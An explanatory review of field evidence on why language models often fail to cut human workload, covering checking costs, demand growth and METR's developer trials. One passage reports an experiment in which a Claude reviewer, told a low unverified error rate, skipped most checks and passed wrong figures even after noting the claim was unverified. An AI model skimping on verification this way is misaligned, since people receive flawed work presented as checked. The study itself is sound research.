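# Why deployed language models often fail to reduce human workload: the field evidence

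## What would it take for a language model to reduce human workload?

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that writes, summarises, answers questions or produces computer code on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employers have brought language models into customer support, software development, medical documentation and ordinary office work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia around the turn of 2026. Of these firms, 69% used some form of AI, most commonly to generate text. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their own firms by 0.7% over the following three years.

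Experiments on single tasks mostly find that people finish sooner with a language model. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, collects the best-known results: programmers using the coding assistant Copilot finished a set exercise in 56% less time, people doing writing assignments took 40% less time and got better grades, and management consultants were 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. Exceptions include a trial by the research group METR (2026), in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 tools. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks studies of single tasks and workers lean heavily towards gains, but says these gains have not yet shown up convincingly in national statistics.

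Hours and staffing have changed much less. More than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found what they call a productivity paradox, which they suspect reflects a delay in revenue. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) rules out average effects larger than 2% on recorded hours in Denmark in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

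That is the puzzle, and it concerns what often happens, which is not what always happens. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed Americans in the summer of 2026 and found that 9% of workers credit AI with saving them eight or more hours a week. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50%. For those freelancers the work really did go away. (Whether total human hours fell is a separate matter, since some former clients presumably now spend time of their own with the chatbot.)

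### Task, job and organisation

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing results at different levels. A task is one piece of work, such as answering a customer's email. A job is everything one person does in a week. An organisation is all of its jobs, plus the queues and handovers between them. A task-level speedup is the fall in a worker's time on one task when they use the tool. To reduce an organisation's hours, that saving has to carry over from the task to the job, and then from the job to the organisation.

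How much time a tool saves across a whole job depends mostly on the share of the job that the task takes up. If a task fills a fifth of the week, a tool that cuts its time by 30% frees 6% of the week. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 and asked how AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took. Problem-solving and data analysis had one of the largest reductions, 11.8%, but the average across 156 tasks was 1.9%. Total working time fell by 3.8% among people who had used AI in the previous week, and by 1.4% when non-users are included.

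Someone then has to decide how to use the freed time. Suh and Oh also asked workers how much they produced compared with a baseline of 100 before AI, and found almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and change in output. They conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. That is plausible, but both figures are the workers' own estimates, and noise in either would push the correlation towards zero. Employers may also fill the time with more work. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI also said their employer had come to expect more work since AI became available, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people use it.

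When time saved in individual jobs doesn't reduce an organisation's workload, the cause is usually a later step that still depends on a person. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, cites research in which large gains on tasks only partly carry through to the final output because later human steps remain bottlenecks. If one lawyer must approve every contract, faster drafting gives that lawyer a longer queue. Small savings are also hard to turn into staffing cuts. If ten employees each save six percent of their week, the total is more than half of one full-time job, but no manager can cut six percent of each employee.

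### Four meanings of workload

In arguments about whether AI reduces workload, "workload" can mean any of four things: the minutes a task takes, the hours people work, the number of people on the payroll, or the intensity of the work (how much people do, how fast, and over how much of the day). Below, "workload" on its own means the human hours an organisation needs to get its work done, including checking, repair and upkeep of the tools. The other meanings matter because studies measure them and one can change without the others.

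If Suh and Oh are right about Korea, tasks there took less time, headcount need not have changed, and the working day became somewhat less busy. At a 200-person American technology company, the day became busier. Doctoral student Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months there observing employees and conducting more than 40 interviews for a study with Aruna Ranganathan. In an interview with Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school, Ye describes employees who took on work that others used to do, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI processes running while they were in meetings. This is work intensification, which means doing more within the same job, either by working faster or by working over more of the day. It can happen even when each task takes less time, as may well have been the case at this company.

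Working hours can also lengthen. *AI and the Extended Workday* uses time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. Most of that period predates ChatGPT, so the result bears on AI in general more than on language models. A drop in headcount can overstate the reduction in workload, because a firm that cuts a tenth of its staff still has the same workload if the remaining employees work enough extra hours to make up the difference.

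### An accounting formula

A simple identity keeps these effects apart:

> hours after = new volume × (unaided time − time saved + checking time) + new tasks + work moved to others

The bracket holds the time for one unit of work, such as a ticket, a clinical note or a code change. The formula accounts for workload but doesn't predict it. It is useful because anyone who says a tool cut workload is making a claim about every term, including any they didn't measure.

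| Term | What it counts | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided time − time saved | The task-level speedup | "Do AI coding tools make individual programmers faster?" |
| Checking time | Verification overhead: time people spend reading, testing and correcting what a model produced | "How much of the time saved goes into checking the output?" |
| New volume | Old volume plus demand expansion: growth in the work people request or attempt because each unit has become cheaper or faster | "Does cheaper output create more work, and who has to do it?" |
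| New tasks | Work that exists only because of the tool, such as writing prompts, overseeing output and setting usage rules | "Do people who use AI at work end up working fewer hours?" |
| Work moved to others | Rerouting: work that leaves the tool's user and lands on a reviewer, a colleague or a customer | "What happens to the rest of a software company when code is written faster?" |
| The whole sum | Hours after, against hours before | "Does AI reduce the work of customer support staff?" and "Do AI tools for notes and patient messages save clinicians time?" |

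In an invented example, a support department handles 1,000 tickets a week at 12 minutes each, or 200 hours of work. A language model that drafts the replies cuts this by 30%, to 140 hours. Reading and correcting the drafts takes 1.2 minutes a ticket, which brings the total to 160 hours. Customers write more often because they get quicker answers, and 15% more tickets raise the total to 184 hours. Keeping the model's reference material current and having colleagues elsewhere in the company handle cases that the drafts got wrong takes another 20 hours. The total is then 204 hours a week, four more than before the department used the model.

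Each number in this example is modest, and small changes reverse the result. If the time saved, the checking time and the 20 extra hours stay the same, total hours fall as long as tickets grow by less than 12.5%. With no growth in tickets, the department would have needed 180 hours, 10% less than at the start. The example shows how a real speedup can vanish, but it isn't evidence that this usually happens. That depends on the measured size of each term.

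Whether the tool saved time also depends on what the 204 hours are compared with. At the old speed, 1,150 tickets would have taken 230 hours. If the extra customers were coming anyway because the company was growing, the tool saved 26 hours a week and the manager avoided hiring. If they wrote in only because answers had become quick, the right baseline is 200 hours and the department gained no time, though its customers got more answers, which is presumably worth something. Both can be true of the same department, and comparing hours before and after cannot distinguish them.

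Anyone filling in the formula from real studies should avoid counting the user's own checking twice. Many trials time a worker from receiving a task to handing it over, so the measured saving already accounts for that checking. Lijo made a similar error in an earlier benchmark, which added time for redoing failed work to completion times that already included it, and has since withdrawn the benchmark. Hours shifted outside the organisation should be listed separately, because a company's payroll hours may fall while total human effort does not, as when a customer has to explain a problem three times to a chatbot.

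Lijo distinguishes two ways to measure time saved. The "stopwatch view" stops counting when the user finishes, while the "ledger view" compares the whole workflow with and without the model, up to the point where somebody uses the result. Suppose two analysts get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other thinks it looks fine and finishes in six. On the stopwatch view the second analyst saves 28 more minutes, but whoever runs into the two wrong figures will have to spend that time, and possibly more, dealing with them.

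### Kinds of evidence, and what each can miss

A randomised trial randomly assigns the tool to people or tasks, so a difference in average times reflects either the tool or chance, and statistics can put limits on the effect of chance. This is the best evidence for a task-level speedup. But a trial usually fixes the tasks in advance and stops timing at handover, so it misses demand expansion and most rerouting. The result also depends on which average is used. Lijo constructs a case in which the tool adds about 10% to the time of a typical task but still removes about 10% of total hours, because it helps most on the long tasks. Trials also need people who are willing to take part. In a later round of its experiment, METR lost developers who did not want to work without AI, while others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, which probably made the tools look weaker than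 they were.

Difference-in-differences compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. If weekly hours fall by one among adopters and by half an hour among everyone else, the estimated effect of the tool is a reduction of half an hour. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish estimates use this method. It can follow real jobs for years, which trials seldom do. However, it assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which may not hold because adopters weren't chosen at random. Official records of hours can also miss unpaid time spent prompting at home, or slack time in the office.

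Software logs record what users do, such as hours active, tickets closed, or pull requests merged (a pull request is a packaged change to a codebase, submitted for review before it is merged). They cover many people cheaply and do not depend on anyone's memory. But logs alone, like surveys, cannot show why heavy users of a tool differ from light ones. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, reports a workplace efficiency survey in which heavy AI users spent as much as 90 minutes more a day at work. AI may have caused the extra time, but it may equally be that people with too much to do use AI more often, and the comparison cannot separate the two. Counts of output can also mislead, because a programmer who splits one change into two pull requests doubles the count without doing more work.

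In a stopwatch study, an observer times each activity in person and can catch things that no system records, such as a colleague leaning over to ask whether a draft is right. This is expensive, so samples are small and observation periods short, and people may behave differently when someone is timing them. Ye's fieldwork involved direct observation but did not time activities. It is good evidence of how work spread into breaks and evenings at one company, but weak evidence of how many hours that added or what would have happened without AI.

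Self-report is the cheapest method and the most common in national figures. The U.S. Census Bureau, in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many additional hours they would have needed without it, and 31% answered one to two. Respondents had to estimate this for a hypothetical week. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog reports that the share of American work hours saved by generative AI has risen from 1.6% to 2.2%, and calls such measurements inherently approximate.

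Some evidence suggests that developers' self-reports overstate the benefits of AI. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of coding assistants. In the studies that set out to measure productivity, 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, against 54.5% of results based on objective measures. Part of the gap may come from the wording of questionnaires. A developer who disagrees that AI improves their productivity could mean that it does nothing or that it does harm, and the questionnaire doesn't distinguish the two. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of results come from different studies of different tasks, and Wittig and colleagues treat their statistical tests as exploratory. They also counted 187 distinct measures of productivity and related outcomes across the 45 studies, so two papers that seem to disagree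 may have measured different things.

Company announcements come last because the company chooses what to announce. Fortune notes that 374 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI on earnings calls, most of them in positive terms. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, who were answering central banks and universities rather than investors, mostly reported no effect. The two sets of firms differ, so this doesn't prove that companies exaggerate on earnings calls, but executives clearly have different incentives when they speak to investors.

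Announcements can also report accurate figures that don't measure human workload. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, it said that leading models could complete them "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". Lijo compares this claim with the figures in OpenAI's own paper. An expert needed 404 minutes for a task, while GPT-5, the company's 2025 model, produced a draft in about four and a half. Reviewing the draft took 109 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average comes to about 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 times, or 1.39 if the expert lets the model try repeatedly. Even if every draft were good enough to use, generating and reviewing it would take about 114 minutes, so the speedup can't exceed roughly 3.6 times unless reviewing becomes faster.

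## How much of the time saved goes into checking the output?

Checking limits how much time a language model can save, however good its drafts are. Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. With a language model, someone spends P minutes specifying the task, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking the draft. Even if every draft is perfect, the task still takes P + L + V minutes, so the speedup can't exceed

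> H / (P + L + V)

If a report takes an hour to write by hand, but three minutes to describe to a language model, two to generate and 15 to check, the model can make the work at most three times as fast. Generating the draft instantly would raise that limit only to 3.3 times, while halving the checking time would raise it to 4.8 times.

This is Amdahl's law applied to a single task. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors can speed up a program only up to a limit, because part of the program has to run on one processor. Here, the human's share of the work sets the limit.

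But people choose how long to spend checking the output. Someone who never checks faces hardly any limit on how much faster they can work, so the speedup depends partly on how much checking is worth doing.

### When is another minute of checking worth it?

Lijo, an independent researcher, treats checking the output as a search for a hidden error. His model, from October 2026, builds on classical search theory.

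In the model, a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same until it is found. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − exp(−V/κ), which is 63% after κ minutes and 86% after 2κ. Repairing an error takes R minutes. Missing it adds c minutes of work later, often for someone else.

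Finding an error therefore saves c − R minutes. The chance that the next minute of checking finds one is roughly (q/κ) × exp(−V/κ), which shrinks the longer the worker has already looked. Checking stops paying when this chance, multiplied by c − R, is worth less than the minute it takes. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

> V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Checking isn't worth doing when the error rate is below the threshold q†. In Lijo's worked example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours (κ = 5, R = 10, c = 600), so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

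| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Errors per 1,000 drafts before checking | Errors per 1,000 drafts after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 300 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 100 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 10 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 5 | 5 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the worker saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but just as many errors get through. The worker stops checking once the remaining risk no longer justifies another minute, and that point depends on κ, R and c, not on the quality of the original drafts. A better language model therefore reduces errors in the finished work only once its error rate falls below the threshold at which checking is worthwhile.

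Recent improvements in accuracy look modest by this measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 6.1% of the model's ChatGPT answers contained an error when it could search the web, down from 8.8% for its predecessor. Under the worked example's assumptions, that drop saves just under two minutes of checking per answer and leaves about ten. Most errors in chat answers presumably waste far less than ten hours, so many users would be right to check less than this. OpenAI advises users to double-check the model's answers "for anything critical".

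The equations make the strong assumptions that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that the worker knows the true error rate and decides in advance how long to check. If the worker instead stops checking at the first error, the number of errors that get through is no longer constant. At a 30% error rate, it falls from 8.5 to 6 per 1,000 drafts. If errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on, the logarithmic rule fails. When a draft contains only a few facts, the worker can check them all and let no errors through.

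The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the worker cares about all the hours lost to a missed error, even when someone else loses them. A worker who counts only one of the ten hours has a threshold of 10%, and so wouldn't check drafts with a 10% error rate. That worker's own timesheet would look efficient. Lijo has tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, but not on people.

### Over-trust looks fast on the clock

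Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes the figure is 1%. If the other assumptions stay the same, the worker checks each draft for less than a minute and seems to save about 12 minutes. But ten times as many errors get through as the worker expects, and dealing with the extra ones takes an average of 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who instead thinks the error rate is ten times higher than it really is wastes only about seven minutes.

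*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2023) reports the same pattern in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants with GPT-4 were faster and did better work on tasks that suited it. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would probably get wrong, because the answer depended on combining information from a spreadsheet and interviews. On that case, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A third group, given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting, took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time.

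Lijo calculates that the tool saved time on this task only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes. Catching and undoing one on a real consulting project would usually take much longer.

It's harder to say whether the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* points out that some AI-generated answers look credible even when they're wrong, which fits over-trust. But a mistake in an experiment harms no client, so a consultant who knew exactly how unreliable GPT-4 was might still have checked very little. An experiment that varied the stakes could separate the two explanations. Because the researchers picked a task that GPT-4 would fail, the result shows what can happen when the model is wrong, but not how often that happens at work.

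People sometimes take more time when they use AI. Lijo cites a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5% higher on reasoning.

Lijo also tested over-trust directly by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs that each gave nine figures about three companies. He planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts one at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. When it knew the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the instructions' time values, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for missed errors.

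Claude corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, and missed errors only where it hadn't looked. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% claim as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, Claude noted that the claim was unverified and then checked nothing. The number of lookups also didn't follow the smooth curve in the equations. In a related test with varying error rates, Claude made either nine lookups or none in 96% of reviews. These results come from one AI model with explicit costs in its prompt, so they aren't direct evidence about people, who may skip checks for other reasons, such as boredom or a deadline.

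In another part of the experiment, a smaller Claude model wrote 140 briefs and made no mistakes of its own, so checking them was a waste of time. Having the larger model review those drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having it write the briefs alone, and neither method let any errors through.

But someone had to audit those briefs to find that out. The 140 clean results give 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 2.1%, which is low enough to skip a full check at the prices in that experiment. To meet the 0.85% threshold in the earlier example, an organisation would have to check 352 drafts in a row on the same kind of task, all of them clean, before it could stop checking.

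### What happens when experts review AI work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) timed experts as they graded AI output on 220 professional tasks. These review times are the main reason OpenAI's "100x" shrinks to the speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 mentioned earlier for GPT-5. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the larger figure leaves out human oversight and integration (quoted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark*).

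With one try per task, the calculation is:

> average time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is now the review time (109 minutes), w is the share of drafts the expert accepts, and H is the time to do the task by hand (404 minutes), which only rejected drafts require. Reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the task by hand, so the expert has to accept more than roughly 28% of drafts to save time. GPT-4o, an older model, produced drafts 327 times as fast as an expert could, but experts preferred its work only 12.5% of the time. An expert who tried it once, then did the task by hand if the draft was rejected, would work at 0.87 times their normal speed. If they kept trying until they got an acceptable draft, their speed would fall to 0.46 times normal.

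These figures are rough, and some of the assumptions probably understate the time AI saves. One is that experts redo every rejected draft in full. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that 29% and used the rest as they were, the speedup would be about 2.2. The assumed review time is probably also too long, because it comes from graders who were seeing a task for the first time and comparing at least two pieces of work. Someone reviewing a single draft in their own job could presumably go faster. Human work often needs review too, and the calculation doesn't include that time.

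Other assumptions favour the AI. The calculation assumes that review is perfect and leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which appeared in about 3% of the losing drafts. It also leaves out the time spent writing instructions. GDPval tasks come with full instructions, but in an ordinary office someone would have to write them, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers gave it less context.

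Newer models save more time, but review is still the main limit on the savings. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, against 38.8% for GPT-5, and worked more than 11 times as fast as the professionals. If experts and reviewers take as long as before, the same formula gives a speedup of about 1.5 with one try and about 2 with repeated tries. The one-try figure falls to about 1.2 if experts accept only drafts that are clearly better than their own. Even with perfect drafts, the limit would be about 2.8. GPT-5's limit is higher, at 3.6, because it takes four and a half minutes per draft, while GPT-5.2 takes about 37 minutes at 11 times an expert's speed. An expert who can do other work while waiting recovers some of that time. GPT-5.2 is a year old and later models presumably win more often, but the limit rises only if review or generation gets faster.

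These speedups are calculations about a hypothetical workflow. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports times for experts who actually did the same 220 tasks with Anthropic's Claude. They took about 23% less time on average than experts working alone, a speedup of about 1.3. That average gives more weight to larger sectors and occupations, and it accounts for time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. However, different people worked with and without Claude, which may explain some of the gap.

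The experts who used Claude also seem to have produced better work. An AI system working alone matched or beat their deliverables only about half as often as it matched or beat those of the unassisted experts. So using AI can make people faster and improve their work, even after they check its output. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on time because an AI judge made the comparisons, and its verdicts matched those of human experts in only 23 of 32 sampled cases.

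For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. The hard part of their work was usually making an AI draft safe to send to a client, rather than drafting. They checked drafts against professional standards, traced sources when the AI's references failed, and rewrote text that didn't fit local institutions or language. Some workers abandoned the tool when repairs took more effort than the draft was worth. The study didn't measure how long this work took, and the tools have improved a lot since the interviews, but workers are still responsible for documents that carry their names.

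### Could checking become cheaper?

People don't always have to reread output to check it. Software tests can run in seconds, a citation can take the reader straight to the relevant paragraph, and a second AI system can look for mistakes.

In Lijo's worked example, with a 10% error rate, tools that halve the time it takes to find an error would cut the best checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 and halve the number of errors that get through. A more accurate language model would reduce the checking time but not the number of missed errors. If the error rate is already below about 2.3%, faster checking makes it worth checking more, so the work takes slightly longer but contains fewer errors. No one has yet tested these predictions on people.

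In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before finishing. The share of runs in which it inspected its own work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, so no one had to spend time finding them, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had egregious formatting errors, down from 86%, so a reviewer would still have had to open them.

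Automated graders come close to matching human judgement, partly because human experts often disagree. The grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This makes it useful for comparing models across hundreds of tasks. It's much less useful for deciding whether a particular contract can go out, since it would disagree with an expert about a third of the time.

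Quick checks also take work to set up. Programmers have test suites and, increasingly, automated code review, but someone has to write the tests and keep them working. Those hours should be counted as time spent on new tasks. Citations save time only if they lead to a real source that supports the claim, which the workers in Kenya and Nigeria often couldn't count on.

The savings should therefore be largest where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A programmer can spend a day finding a bug and then confirm the fix in a minute. The consultants' business case was probably the opposite, because the only sure way to check GPT-4's answer was to go through the spreadsheet and the interviews again. In that case V is nearly as large as H, and a careful worker saves almost nothing.

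## Do AI coding tools make individual programmers faster?

Programmers can check much of their work by running it, so they should be among the people who save the most time with a language model. In the Copilot experiment mentioned earlier, Sida Peng and colleagues reported in 2023 that programmers with the tool built a simple web server in 55.8% less time. That estimate is rough, because Lijo gives its interval as 21% to 89%, which ranges from a modest gain to finishing nine times as fast. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) misreports the result as a 55.8% increase in productivity. Someone who needs only 44% of the time gets about 2.3 times as much done per hour, an increase of 126%.

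Writing a small web server isn't typical of a programmer's job. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the programmers could see the tests their code had to pass, and that the model had probably been trained on many similar programs. In 2024, Elise Paradis and colleagues also gave programmers a set task and found a smaller speedup of 21%.

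Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran randomised trials of AI assistants with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. They found that the assistants raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The gain varied a lot between companies and people. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers got most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their codebase well had little or no measurable speedup.

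Cui and colleagues counted finished work but didn't time it. Becker and colleagues point out that smaller pull requests could have raised the count.

### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR tried to avoid both weaknesses. They used real tasks, and the developers defined each one before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so splitting up the work afterwards couldn't inflate the result.

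Sixteen experienced open-source developers took part and were paid $150 an hour. They worked on projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The average project was ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, put the finished code through their project's normal review, and logged the time they spent before and after that review.

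The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Since they were free to ignore the tools, they must have kept using them on tasks where the tools slowed them down.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%, about 40 percentage points from the measured result. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% on average and 54 machine learning researchers predicting 38%. The developers weren't bad at estimating time in general, since their predictions of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But a developer who has just finished a task with AI knows only how long it took, and it is apparently very hard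 to guess how long it would have taken without AI.

Becker and colleagues then looked at 20 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between subsets of tasks. They found evidence that five contributed. The first was the over-optimism. The second was that the codebases were large and complex, and the third was that they relied on unwritten knowledge that the models didn't have. Fourth, the developers knew the code so well that AI could add less, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. Fifth, the models were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code they accepted.

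The developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. This overhead alone doesn't explain their 19% slowdown, especially since they also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information.

The evidence was unclear for nine explanations. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace because the work was easier. Developers also wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, which might mean that they did more than the task required. If that extra work had caused the slowdown, developers who reported that their tasks had grown should have slowed down more than the others, but they slowed down less.

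The evidence did not support six possible explanations for the slowdown, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still slowed down, by 24%. The trial had so few participants that comparisons between subsets are only suggestive, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They think their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

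### The same data can give 19%, 24% or 34%

The choice of average matters here too. METR's 19% figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, which in effect compares typical tasks. Lijo reanalysed METR's public data and found that AI increased the total time by 24%, a measure that would matter more to someone paying for the developers' hours.

| Question | Adjusted for predicted difficulty | Unadjusted |
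|---|---|---|
| How much longer does a typical task take with AI? | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| How many more hours does the work take in total with AI? | 24.0% | 33.7% |

Random assignment happened to give the AI group somewhat longer tasks. The developers had predicted that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average and the others 106. Becker and colleagues also report the unadjusted 34%, but the adjusted figures are better estimates because they correct for this imbalance.

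The remaining gap, between 19% and 24%, comes mostly from spread. Task times with AI varied more, and a few very long tasks raise the total much more than they change the typical case. If times follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve after taking logarithms), the average equals the typical time multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread. Lijo finds σ = 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without, after accounting for predicted difficulty. The slowdown in total hours should therefore be

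> 1.188 × exp((0.66² − 0.60²)/2) ≈ 1.23

or about 23%, close to the 24% that he estimates directly.

Lijo also shows that the trial can't establish which tasks AI helped with, because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it. The data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. The average slowdown is also uncertain. A statistical method designed for small groups gives an interval from −0.2% to 42%, which barely includes zero. Lijo calculates that a trial of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% slowdown would take about 1,350 tasks.

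### Why METR doesn't trust its follow-up

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The trial had 57 developers, who completed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. The ten who had taken part in the earlier trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

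METR's "speedup of -18%" for returning developers means they took an estimated 18% less time, although a negative speedup sounds like a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) criticises posts that present the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both intervals include zero, and METR describes its data as only very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown since early 2025.

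Developers' reluctance to work without AI was the main problem. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had withheld some tasks. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. At least one participant in the earlier trial had also held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, as described in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

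Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them but cuts the other two to 12 minutes each, so the full list takes 16.4 hours instead of 20, a saving of 18%. If the developer submits only the eight tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will show no saving. Randomisation can't fix this, because the other two tasks never enter the trial.

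This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on average. But someone can overestimate all the savings and still rank the tasks correctly, and the difference between two hours and 20 hours is hard to miss. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that seems right. It also says these problems seem to affect a minority of developers and tasks. This limits the bias for the average developer, but the estimates still leave out many of the heaviest users.

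Several other problems point the same way or make the figures harder to interpret:

- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, work without AI looks faster than it was.
- METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand.
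- Some developers worked on another task while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each had taken. If an agent spends an hour on one task while its user spends that hour on a second, logging the hour against both hides the whole saving.
- Some developers said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, or that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had an agent.

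The returning developers are the most informative group because they had also taken part in the trial that found a slowdown. Their result changed from a slowdown to a speedup in well under a year. The speedup is larger on Lijo's measure of total hours, which shows 25% less time. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may be the ones who least mind working without AI.

### Developers now report much larger gains

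Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. But AI didn't save the researcher two days of work, because without it they would never have built the dashboard. People who switch to tasks that AI does quickly will honestly report large speedups, but the value of their work will rise much less, and they may not work any fewer hours.

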